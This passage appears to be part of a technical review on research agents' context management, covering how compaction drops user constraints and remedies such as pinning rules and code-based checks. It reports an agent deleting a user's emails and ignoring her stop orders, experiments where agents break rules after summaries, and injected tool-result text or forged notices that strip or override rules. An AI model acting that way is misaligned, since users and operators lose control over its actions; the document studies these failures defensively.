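Xia and colleagues call a run an inconclusive search failure if the agent gave up or gave a wrong answer it was unsure of. A model assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs. GLM-4.7 gave up in 38.6% of its BrowseComp runs and gave an unsure wrong answer in 19.6%, so 58.2% were inconclusive search failures. Only 8.0% ended in a confident wrong answer. MiniMax-M2.5 gave up in only 5.2% of its runs but gave unsure wrong answers in 48.2%.

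None of the four models filled its context window on BrowseComp. Confident mistakes tended to come early, and inconclusive failures became the main kind of failure as runs grew longer, well before the window was full. Inconclusive failures were also common among failed runs on questions that the same model usually answered correctly, so these agents could have found the answer but stopped too soon.

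This may be partly because harder questions produce both longer runs and more failures. But even among runs of similar length, agents failed inconclusively more often when they struggled in a larger share of their steps. Longer runs also failed more often when the share of struggling steps was similar. Xia and colleagues conclude that a record of failed searches makes an agent more likely to stop. Similarly, agents in the goal-drift experiments seemed to continue the pattern of their own earlier replies.

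Prompting agents to continue after an inconclusive ending barely helps. When Xia and colleagues did this up to twice per run, the rate of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. The new instruction was the most recent text in the context, so its position can't explain the small effect.

### Context management as a way to buy more search

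Removing old text worked much better. Xia and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. These are the BrowseComp results, with everything except the number of tool calls in percent:

| Method | Qwen3.5 correct | Tool calls | Inconclusive | No answer | GLM-4.7 correct | Tool calls | Inconclusive | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0 | 21.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 27.7 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
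| Summarise by length | 46.6 | 57.7 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 1.4 | 41.6 |
| Summarise by turns | 46.6 | 53.7 | 1.8 | 38.4 | 44.0 | 65.3 | 0.2 | 48.8 |
| Summarise by difficulty | 45.8 | 53.4 | 4.6 | 37.0 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 1.6 | 43.4 |
| Discard all | 44.6 | 40.8 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 33.6 | 10.2 |
| Keep latest three turns | 43.8 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 42.0 | 50.3 | 39.0 | 5.8 |
| Keep latest and summarise | 48.2 | 46.8 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
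| Sub-agents | 54.0 | 57.4 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 3.8 | 42.6 |

Every method raised accuracy and made the agent search more. Xia and colleagues therefore describe context management as a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each question to get better answers. With a shorter context, the agent sees fewer signs of failure at once, so it keeps searching when it would otherwise have stopped.

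The extra search often ends without an answer. With length-triggered summaries, GLM-4.7's inconclusive failures fell by 56.8 points, while correct answers rose by 15.2 points and runs that used up their turns without answering rose by 41.6. In net terms, about a quarter of the drop in inconclusive failures became correct answers. Someone who needs a report would have to decide whether an unfinished search is better than an unsure answer.

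The table also suggests that the agent's record of its own failures matters more than the old pages. Deleting only old page text left the rate of inconclusive failures between 19.4% and 39.0%, while summaries, which also replace the agent's reasoning, cut it to under 5%. Summaries also shorten the context more, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the drop. Mittal's agents did worse with a shortened history, but they depended on their earlier results, whereas much of a failed search consists of dead ends.

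Changing the length trigger gives more direct evidence of the effect on searching. When Xia and colleagues lowered Qwen3.5's trigger from 64,000 tokens to 32,000, its tool calls rose from 41.7 to 57.7 and inconclusive failures fell from 20.2% to 2.4%. Accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, a difference within the variation between runs.

The best method varied. On BrowseComp-Plus, GLM-4.7 did best when it kept only its latest three turns, which raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 80.2%, while sub-agents raised it to only 71.2%. On xbench-DeepSearch, where inconclusive failures were rarer, most gains were small. Xia and colleagues recommend sub-agents for models that are strong agents, and keeping recent turns with a summary for weaker ones. GLM-5.0's results fit this advice, since sub-agents raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 60.0% on BrowseComp. But the evidence comes from only three models,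 and Qwen3.5 started just 1.2 points ahead of GLM-4.7 on that benchmark.

Reports from developers also link accuracy to the amount of searching. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) ranks several methods on 200 BrowseComp questions and finds that accuracy rises with the number of steps. Discarding everything gave 66.0% with 302 steps per question, and a team of agents gave 68.5% with 721. The team took 419 more steps per question for the equivalent of five more correct answers in 200. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps recent results and fully resets the context if it still grows too long. It reports that this method scored 75.9% on BrowseComp, again because the agent could take more steps.

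Resets also help in these tests because each one gives the agent a fresh attempt at the question. *SciLENS* (2026) therefore rejects discard-all as a measure of what an agent can do in a single session, although that method scored highest. In the same experiments, keeping the five most recent tool results consistently worked better than keeping twenty.

If more attempts help, a harness could also run a plain agent several times. Xia and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 eight times per BrowseComp question without any context management and took the most common answer, which was correct 52.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62.3% when they first removed runs in which the agent had given up or was unsure. On xbench-DeepSearch, repeated plain runs could match or beat the best managed agent for the same number of tool calls. The managed agent stayed ahead on the other two benchmarks, so the number of searches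 doesn't fully explain the benefit of context management. Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare, which a 1,200-word report on heat pumps doesn't provide.

### Harder questions and newer models

BrowseComp has become an easier test since these methods appeared. Zhao and colleagues report that the best scores rose from 30% to over 90% in about ten months. They built LoHoSearch as a harder test, using a graph of 7.62 million Wikipedia entries and the links between them. A program picks obscure entries and describes them through relations that many other entries share, adding conditions until only one answer fits. Automatic checks and human review left 544 questions, and the best model, GPT-5.5, answered 34.74% of them correctly.

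Zhao and colleagues then tried context management on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some versions added a checking step, in which the harness tested whether an answer met every condition in the question before the agent could submit it. The scores are in percent:

| Method | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| No context management | 58.84 | 10.02 |
| Summary | 63.90 | 11.31 |
| Discard all | 67.10 | 12.41 |
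| Summary and check | 67.81 | 15.35 |
| Discard all and check | 72.87 | 16.82 |

The best combination raised the agent's score by 14.03 points on BrowseComp and 6.80 on LoHoSearch. The LoHoSearch gain increased the score there by two thirds but removed less than 8% of the agent's failures, compared with 34% on BrowseComp. Discarding old text added 2.39 points on LoHoSearch, and checking the conditions added another 4.41.

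These questions may need more searching than the agent could do. DeepSeek's successful runs averaged 61 tool calls on LoHoSearch and 35 on BrowseComp. The harness also removed nothing until the context was 80% full, at roughly 160,000 tokens. If DeepSeek gives up early, as Xia and colleagues' models did, removal would often come too late. Repeated attempts had more effect. For 38.3% of the questions, at least one of 16 separate runs found the right answer. Choosing the run with the highest stated confidence gave the right answer to 24.6%, though this took 16 times the compute of a single run.

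Su, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Is Multimodal*, tested a newer model and also found that the benefit of managing history depended on the benchmark. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a 128,000-token window and began managing its history at 64,000 tokens. On 200 English BrowseComp questions, accuracy rose from 59.8% with the full history to between 71.3% and 75.8% with managed history, depending on the method. The highest score came from turning older history into images, which the model could read using fewer tokens. All the methods also cut total token use, from 1.03 million per run to 0.79 million or less. But on a newer xbench test the full history scored highest, at 71.7%, and on Seal-0 no method improved accuracy by even half a point.

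In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that summaries sharply lowered task success, which appears to contradict all of this. They took 79 BrowseComp tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had solved in all three runs, stopped a successful run of each partway, and had one of 12 recent models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length. Opus 4.8 then continued from the summary. With the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, it finished 62.0% of the tasks. Averaged over all 12 summarisers, success was 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through the run and 34.6% at three quarters.

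Chen and colleagues allowed the agent only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so it couldn't make up for lost information by searching again. The agent had also already solved every task reliably, so there were no stuck searches that a summary could help. Their results therefore measure the harm from summarising, while the comparison by Xia and colleagues measures the combined effect of that harm and the benefit of further searching. A harness that summarises a search that is going well loses information and may gain little.

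Chen and colleagues also found that the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done when a summary had left out something critical. Summaries that presented a tentative finding as settled were more common when the agent stopped early with a wrong result. Late summaries did less harm in programming tasks, where the agent's files still held its work. A search agent usually has no such backup, because what it has learned exists only in its context.

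### What an accuracy score leaves out

The search benchmarks in these comparisons ask for a fact. A question may contain many conditions, but they describe the answer, so an agent that forgets one will probably get the answer wrong. The score does not depend on whether an agent follows an instruction about how to search, such as keeping a client's name out of every query, and none of these comparisons tested whether agents follow such instructions.

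More searching could even make violations more likely. Qwen3.5 made 21.7 tool calls without context management and 57.4 with sub-agents, where its accuracy was 19 points higher. If every call carried a 1% risk of leaking the name, the chance of at least one leak would be about 20% without context management and 44% with sub-agents. A shorter context might reduce the risk per call, but accuracy scores don't measure this.

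Some of the tests also protected the instructions from being summarised, which other harnesses don't do. Chen and colleagues carried the system prompt and the task forward word for word, and Zhao and colleagues restarted their agent with the original question. In the OpenCode setup that Salle and colleagues tested, the summary also replaced the user's first message. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long programming and research tasks whether the harness summarised early or late. But in the programming tasks, the first summary dropped, on average, about one of the user's three rules.

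## How summaries drop instructions, and how to preserve them

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. Her request ended with the condition "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the agent lost the condition, and it began deleting emails. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer that hosted it.

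The evidence that compaction was the cause is Yue's own account, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes to her. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent also ignored the orders to stop that she sent after the deletions had begun. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that, before the incident, she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one. Researchers have since reproduced the main failure in controlled tests.

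### Why the goal survives and the conditions don't

To compact a context, the harness usually prompts a model to write a summary that will let the work continue. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints two of these prompts. Anthropic's prompt calls for anything that would help to finish the task, such as its current state and the next steps, but doesn't mention constraints. OpenClaw's, known as the Pi prompt, has seven fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences.

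In tests by Wang and colleagues, summarizing shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, and the summaries were about as long as those of histories a tenth the size. For the heat-pump run, a summary of a few hundred tokens would have to cover three suppliers' efficiency ratings, warranties and delivery times, the failed searches and the next steps. The agent can take those steps without knowing the rule against contacting suppliers. Salle and colleagues suggest that models leave constraints out because an agent can continue without them, even though it needs them to continue correctly.

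A model could also infer the goal from the history if the brief were missing, because every query and note in the run is about heat pumps. But the history gives no evidence of a prohibition that the agent has obeyed. For example, a run in which the agent emailed no suppliers looks the same with or without a rule against emailing them.

Salle and colleagues studied 44 real sessions in which programmers worked with a coding agent. They had a model list the constraints that the programmers had stated before a summary, which came to 269. The summaries that followed dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could touch.

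### How much summaries lose

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT to measure the loss of side constraints, which they sort into five types:

| Type | What it limits | Example from the test | Heat-pump counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but don't send them | Don't contact the suppliers |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to a tool | Keep the user's phone number out of files | Keep the client's name out of queries |
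| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before every answer | Use sources from 2025 or later |
| Preference | Which acceptable option it picks | Cite primary sources over secondary ones | Use the price list when prices differ |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use only bullet points | Write 1,200 words |

The three scenarios are long chats, work with tools, and deep research. The deep research scenario uses 50 finished runs of about 100,000 tokens each, in which a single user message leads to roughly 300 turns of searching and reading. Wang and colleagues added one of 15 constraints to that message, compacted the run, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the constraint was still in the compacted version. A human checked 50 of the judgments and agreed with all of them.

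Average retention was 17%. That figure covers eight ways of compacting in three scenarios, and individual results ranged from 0% to 98%. These are the results for the research scenario, in percent:

| Method | Constraint retained | Compliant choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.0 | 52.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 1.1 | 53.1 |
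| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 3.6 | 54.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 8.4 | 53.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 19.6 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 26.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 98.0 | 85.7 |

(The GPT-5.4-mini tests used longer histories of 220,000 tokens and fewer trials.)

For the last column, gpt-oss-120b read the compacted context and a new request, then chose between a response that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. With the full history and no constraint, it chose the compliant response 49.1% of the time, which is close to guessing. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

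$ER = \frac{c_{comp} - c_{none}}{c_{best} - c_{none}}$

Here $c_{comp}$ is compliance after compaction, $c_{none}$ is compliance without the constraint, and $c_{best}$ is compliance when the constraint comes straight after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, the ratio is (56.2 − 49.1) / (96.1 − 49.1), or about 15%.

The model followed the constraint more often in a short, summarized context than when the whole history was kept. It made the compliant choice about 96% of the time when the constraint came after a summary, compared with 70.7% when the constraint came at the start of an uncompacted research run.

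Asking for constraints helps preserve them, but how much depends heavily on the model and the conversation. The Pi prompt, which has a heading for constraints, raised GPT-5.4-mini's retention from 26% to 98% in the research scenario. In long chats, though, the same model and prompt retained only 6.7%, worse than with the Anthropic prompt. Wang and colleagues also added a sentence asking for every lasting constraint to the Anthropic prompt. In the chats, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

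A brief is also easily lost because it comes at the start of the history. In the tool scenario, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt retained 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model favouring text close to the summary request, which comes at the end of the history. Halving the history raised retention from the first message to 59%. Marking a constraint as important also raised retention, in one case from 9% to 22%. Repeating a constraint helped too, with the fastest gains over the first ten repetitions and little more after about 30.

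These tests may exaggerate the loss, because the researchers added the constraints to runs that agents had completed without them. In a real run, the agent might repeat a rule while working, which could make the summariser more likely to keep it. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested 126 constraints from real software projects, which the agents had seen from the start, and retention was still at most 28.6%. But in the real programming sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, 81% of constraints survived overall, partly because many of them described the product itself. The 17% average shows that the loss is common in these tests, but it is a poor forecast for any particular product.

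### From a lost rule to a broken one

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with an agent running gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked for suggestions and instructed the agent not to act until told to. The harness compacted the context once, at 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion. The researchers continued each of 20 compacted runs separately with each of five phrases, such as "Keep going", producing 100 sessions.

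No agent deleted an email before compaction, but agents did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and agents deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary included it.

The before-and-after comparison has a weakness, since an agent that has read most of an inbox may be more willing to delete things than one that has just started. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second test with the same summaries and inboxes but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the lost rule accounts for more than half of the violations. In one of the remaining 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, deleting eight emails.

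*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each trial stated the rule, added routine work, compacted the history, and then made a request that the rule prohibited. Software checked the agent's tool call. When the rule was still in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. With no rule at all, the rate was 47%.

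On five of the models, Chen had another model judge whether each rule had survived in the compacted context. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it hadn't. Chen then edited GLM-5.1's summaries. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it, and never when Chen put it back. This is strong evidence that deleting the rule causes the violations, at least in short contexts. Chen's uncompacted comparison was only 5,900 tokens long, or about a page and a half of the heat-pump run, so it can't rule out that rules also lose influence in much longer contexts.

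Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. These are the violation rates in percent, with 15 trials in each cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM had seemed to follow the rules best, but it broke them in 53% of trials when given DeepSeek's summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. The table better supports the claim that the summariser matters than the claim that the agent doesn't, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of trials when DeepSeek was the agent and 33% when Claude was. Still, a developer who assigns summaries to a different model should test what that model leaves out.

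The effect of compaction also depends on where a rule comes from. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness didn't summarise. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. In the heat-pump run, the operator's ban on client names would probably survive, but the user's ban on contacting suppliers would be at risk.

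Violations also rose more for rules specific to one organisation than for general safety rules. The average increase was 50 points for rules such as a $100 spending limit, but only 6 for rules such as not deleting a production database. Models often refuse requests that break general safety rules without being told to, but they have no built-in reason to follow a research instruction such as rejecting sources from 2023.

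The summariser reads retrieved pages along with everything else, so a page can make it omit a rule. Chen found that text in a tool result could do this, which is a form of prompt injection aimed at the harness's memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the first wording Chen tried, but the most effective of several wordings led to violations in 65% of trials.

A dropped rule leads to a violation only if the agent later has an occasion to break it. Chen's trials always created one, but ordinary work often doesn't. In the coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Agents violated 29% of those that did, compared with 19% of the constraints that the summary had kept. With so few cases, the difference could be chance. In a separate programming test, agents broke dropped rules in 0.6% of cases and retained rules in 0.3%, a difference that also wasn't statistically significant.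 The risk in a research run therefore depends on how often the agent has an occasion to break the rule. It could leak the client's name in any query, but it may never have a reason to email a supplier.

### One summary after another

A long run needs several summaries, and each is based on the last. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) sets out the process, which can be written as

$M_t = C(M_{t-1}, H_t)$

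where $M_t$ is the new summary, $M_{t-1}$ is the previous one, $H_t$ is the history since then, and $C$ is the model that summarises. The agent has no other record of the older history. If $M_1$ omits the ban on contacting suppliers, the model that writes $M_2$ has no way to find it unless the ban appears again in the new history.

The programming test by Salle and colleagues measured this with three rules from the user's first message. The agent had to write an original program, without copying the reference program and without using the internet. Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 held steady, but the summaries lost the rules, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist:

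| Summary | Average number of rules missing (of 3) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% |

This is much slower than it would be if the losses were independent. If each summary had a one-in-three chance of dropping each rule still present, the share left after ten summaries would be

$(2/3)^{10} \approx 0.02$

or 2%, not 36%. Differences between models probably explain much of the gap. On average GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three rules and GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76, while Claude Opus 4.6's lacked only 0.51. A mixture of models that lose most rules and a model that keeps most of them produces a fast early drop and a slow decline afterwards. A rule that has made it into one summary as a clear line of text may also be easy to copy into the next.

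The mix of models also affects the later rows. When the harness summarised at 160,000 tokens, the lowest threshold in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 needed about five summaries per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28, so the thirtieth summaries came mostly from models that were bad at keeping rules. Part of the decline therefore reflects a change in which models are counted. Chen's test repeated compaction within each trial, and violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

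A developer who tunes a harness on task scores alone would miss all of this. When Salle and colleagues scored every run that broke a rule as zero, scores did fall as summaries accumulated. But longer runs have more summaries and more time to break a rule, so this doesn't show that the summaries caused the drop.

### Pinning the brief

The most direct remedy is to leave the instructions out of the summary altogether. In pinning, the harness stores them separately and reinserts them word for word after each compaction. For the heat pumps it would work like this:

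1. Before the first search, the harness saves a copy of the user's brief outside the context.
2. When the context reaches its limit, a model summarises the searches and the pages.
3. The harness builds a new context from the operator's rules, the saved brief, the summary and the most recent step.
4. It checks that the rules are present, then calls the agent.

*RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with compaction, uses a similar layout. It keeps the original task prompt, adds the summary as a new user message, and appends the agent's last action with its result.

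Chen's version pins only the rules and checks at each step that the context still contains them. It cut violations from 30% to 0% across all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning also didn't make agents refuse legitimate requests. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was only part of the conversation.

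A whole brief takes up more than 47 tokens but still only a small share of the context. In a context capped at 32,000 tokens, the heat-pump instructions take up about 6%, and including the price list would raise that to 25%. A harness could instead keep the list in a file and pin the user's sentence about it and the file's location, so the agent can look up prices when it needs them.

Some products already do part of this. Anthropic's *Context window*, a guide to its programming agent Claude Code, says the agent reloads a project's main instruction file after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain files load into the conversation, so the summary replaces them along with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic advises putting any rule that must survive compaction in the main file. A code change to OpenClaw, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, lets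 operators choose which sections of an instruction file to reinsert after compaction. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that Yue's agent responded to the incident by editing its own memory file, whose contents survive compaction.

OpenAI's compaction service is harder to check because it returns an encrypted item, which a developer can't search for a missing rule. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes documentation saying that all earlier user messages are kept word for word, and the example in OpenAI's *Compact conversation* does keep the user's message. But OpenAI's guide to the service says only that the new context can include items from the old one. An operator who depends on the brief can look for it among the readable messages and add it again if it is missing.

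### Extracting constraints as they arrive

Pinning the first message isn't enough if the user adds conditions later, and a session with hundreds of messages may be too long to keep in full. Wang and colleagues use a second, smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to extract the constraints from each user message as it arrives, so the extractor never has to find a rule among 100,000 tokens of other text.

Suppose the heat-pump agent offers to list prices without tax and the user replies, "Yes, do that from now on." The extractor receives the reply, the list of constraints so far, and the agent's previous message, which shows what "that" refers to. It writes the new constraint as one sentence with a short quotation as evidence, and the harness adds it to the list unless it is a duplicate. After each compaction, the harness puts the whole list after the summary.

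In the research scenario, this list contained 95.1% of the constraints, and compliance rose from 53.7% to 96.3%. The list contained 93.7% of the constraints in the tool scenario and 90.3% in the chats. The extractor skips web pages and tool results, so a web page can't directly add a constraint to the list. Skipping them also kept extraction to 0.03 seconds for a research run with one user message, while a chat with hundreds of messages took up to 13 seconds. The extractor was weakest on limits on actions, retaining 88.2% across the three scenarios, so a ban on contacting suppliers is among the rules more likely to be lost.

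The high scores may not carry over to an ordinary research brief. The test constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognise. The extractor is instructed to keep only instructions that would still apply if the user later asked about something unrelated, and to ignore those that belong to the current task. The 1,200-word limit and the status of the price list both belong to the current task, so the extractor could leave them out while following its prompt. For a typical research run, with one long brief and perhaps two or three later messages, pinning everything the user wrote would be safer.

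### Revoked and conflicting rules

A rule preserved through every summary can remain in force after the user no longer wants it. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds rules to a list but never removes them. If the user shortens the report from 1,200 words to 800, the extractor may add the new limit and leave the old one in place, or mistake the new limit for a duplicate and discard it. If the user later allows the agent to contact one supplier, the original ban remains on the list.

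Keeping the user's messages word for word and in order helps somewhat, because the agent can see which instruction came last. A harness that stores rules separately needs to mark which rules have been replaced and record who made each change, because a user can withdraw their own ban on contacting suppliers but not the operator's ban on client names.

It is hard to record who changed a rule when the evidence is itself text in the context. Chen tested pinned rules against forged notices that withdrew them. A notice that arrived in a tool result and was then summarised led to violations in 2% of trials. One that imitated the operator and stayed in the recent, unsummarised part of the context led to violations in 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as the operator's and stating that nothing in the conversation could override it reduced this to 10%. Chen argues that fixing this weakness requires sending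 the operator's changes through a separate channel, outside the text that the model reads.

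## Restating the request and checking the report against it

Keeping an instruction in the context doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. The chatbots that Zhu and Yuan tested could usually restate the rules they had just broken. So developers also repeat instructions at the point in a run where they apply, enforce some of them in software, and check the finished report against the brief.

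### Settling the brief first

According to OpenAI's *Deep research* guide, before ChatGPT's deep research feature searches, a model generates questions about the user's preferences, goals and constraints. A model then rewrites the request and the answers as a more detailed prompt for the research model. Developers who call the research models directly have to build these steps themselves, because those models never generate questions about missing information. OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* includes sample prompts for an agent that generates two or three questions and another that rewrites the query.

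For the heat pumps, it would be useful to ask whether to compare purchase prices or running costs over ten years. The rewriting step carries the same risk as a summary, since a model could soften or omit the ban on contacting suppliers. The harness can reduce that risk by passing on the user's own words with the rewritten prompt.

OpenAI's advice on clarifying questions has changed with its models. *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) told developers to have research agents cover every plausible reading of a request instead of asking about it, which would be hard to do in 1,200 words. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when the answer could change the result, and it accepts corrections while it works. Neither guide reports a test of whether clarifying questions improve research reports.

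A harness can also show the user a plan before the search starts. MyScholarQA lets users review the research actions it proposes, as Sharma and Suchdev note in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026). An approved plan is worth keeping throughout the run because the user has had a chance to correct it. But it should include the user's rules as well as the topics, preferably in the user's own words.

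### Reminders and task lists

Pydantic's *System Reminders* documents a reminder component for an open-source agent harness. It works like this:

1. Before each call to the model, the harness checks whether a reminder is due. The developer might schedule one for every fifth call, or for any call after step 20.
2. The harness adds the reminder at the end of the context, after the latest tool result.
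3. The harness leaves the reminder out of the saved history, so old reminders don't pile up.

Placing reminders at the end also saves money, because providers charge less for the opening part of a context if it hasn't changed since the last call. Inserting a reminder at the start would change that part and lose the discount.

One of Pydantic's ready-made reminders repeats the user's first request, with an instruction to check that the next action serves that request. In the heat-pump run, this reminder would repeat the 1,200-word limit even if the user had since changed it to 800, and it would omit the operator's rules. A reminder drawn from an up-to-date list of rules would avoid both problems. The harness could then send the rule about client names before each query, and the word limit and the citation rule just before the agent writes.

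Pydantic's reminders enter the context as user text, which ranks below the operator's instructions. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how a developer can instead add a system message partway through the conversation, which applies as a system instruction. If the harness repeated an operator's rule this way, the rule would keep its rank.

A task list can work the same way. Pydantic's planning component puts the agent's current plan at the end of the context, where the agent rereads it. The heat-pump list might show that the agent has finished the warranty terms for two suppliers and still has the third to do. Since the agent updates the list, the harness should keep the rules in a part that the agent can't edit.

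Pydantic cites no test of its reminders, and other evidence is mixed. In the compaction experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model followed a rule more often when the rule came right after a summary than when it came at the start of a full research run, but the two contexts also differed in length. In the rerun by Kirgis and colleagues, having the model read an instruction file on every turn didn't prevent most of the earlier failures.

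*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared instructions placed in the system message, the user's message and text from tools. Position had a small effect overall, but models followed the instruction less often when it came through a tool (26%, against 55%). A harness should therefore send a reminder as a separate message after a tool result rather than inside the result.

OpenAI has also become more cautious about repetition. Singh and Okcular advised having GPT-5.2 restate the user's constraints before answering when the input exceeds about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* instead recommends stating each instruction once. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI warns that repeating "ask first" can make the model seek approval for safe actions.

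These figures don't show that a well-timed reminder does harm. They don't isolate the effect of repetition, because OpenAI's advice on leaner prompts also covers removing examples and simplifying tool descriptions. Stating a rule twice in one system prompt is also different from repeating it 60 pages later. For a research run, a reasonable approach is to state each rule once at the start and repeat it only when the agent is about to do something the rule covers.

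### A full brief for each sub-agent

A sub-agent needs to be given the rules because it starts with an empty context. The sub-agent that looks up warranties for the heat-pump report should get the three suppliers' names, the exact question, the date rule, the ban on contacting suppliers, and a request to return each term with its source and publication date. It doesn't need the word limit, which only the writer can apply. It also doesn't need the client's name, and it can't put the name in a query if it never receives it.

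Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends wrapping instructions, background and input in separate labelled tags so that the model is less likely to confuse them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra may delegate less than a developer wants and responds well to instructions about when to delegate. It is also more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, so OpenAI recommends checking those files and stating whose instructions take precedence.

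According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, sub-agents improved Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. But an accuracy score doesn't measure whether sub-agents follow the rules they are given.

### Rules that code can enforce

A model may not follow a reminder, but code can block some violations and detect others. OpenAI recommends checking the arguments of tool calls against a fixed format or text pattern, and lets developers limit the number of calls in a run. Users of ChatGPT's deep research have been able to limit searches to trusted sites since February 2026, according to youngju.dev's *Deep Research Agents Practical Guide* (2026).

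The rules for the heat-pump report divide like this:

| Rule | Checked by | How | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No client name in a query | Code | Reject any query that contains the name | A misspelling or a description identifies the client |
| Sources from 2025 or later | Code | Remove results with earlier publication dates | The date is wrong or missing, or a new page repeats an old test |
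| Don't contact the suppliers | Code | Provide no tool that sends messages or submits forms | Another program with wider access does it |
| 1,200 words | Code | Count them | The agent cuts something important |
| Cite every figure | Code | Flag numbers that have no citation | The cited page doesn't support the number |
| Compare the three suppliers | Model | Judge whether the report treats all three on the same points | The judge misses a gap |
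| Use the price list's figures | Model | Match each price to the right product in the list | The judge confuses two similar products |

A filter on queries has to run before the search, because the agent can't take back a query once the search provider has received it. A word count can wait until the draft is finished. It is worth having something other than the model do the count, since the numerical rules that Zhu and Yuan's chatbots broke all involved counting.

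### Testing the draft

For the final check, the harness turns the brief into a checklist:

1. Before the research starts, it writes each condition as a separate yes-or-no question next to the original wording. At that point the agent hasn't read any web pages that could influence the list.
2. When the draft is ready, code tests the rules it can check. A model judges the others and quotes the passage behind each verdict.
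3. The agent receives all the failed items in one message and repairs the draft.
4. The harness runs the whole list again, including the items that passed.

This kind of check raised scores on LoHoSearch, where the conditions describe a short answer. A report needs a separate pass or fail for each rule, because its average score can be high despite a serious violation. For example, a draft that passes nine of ten equally weighted items scores 90% even if the one it fails is the operator's rule on dates.

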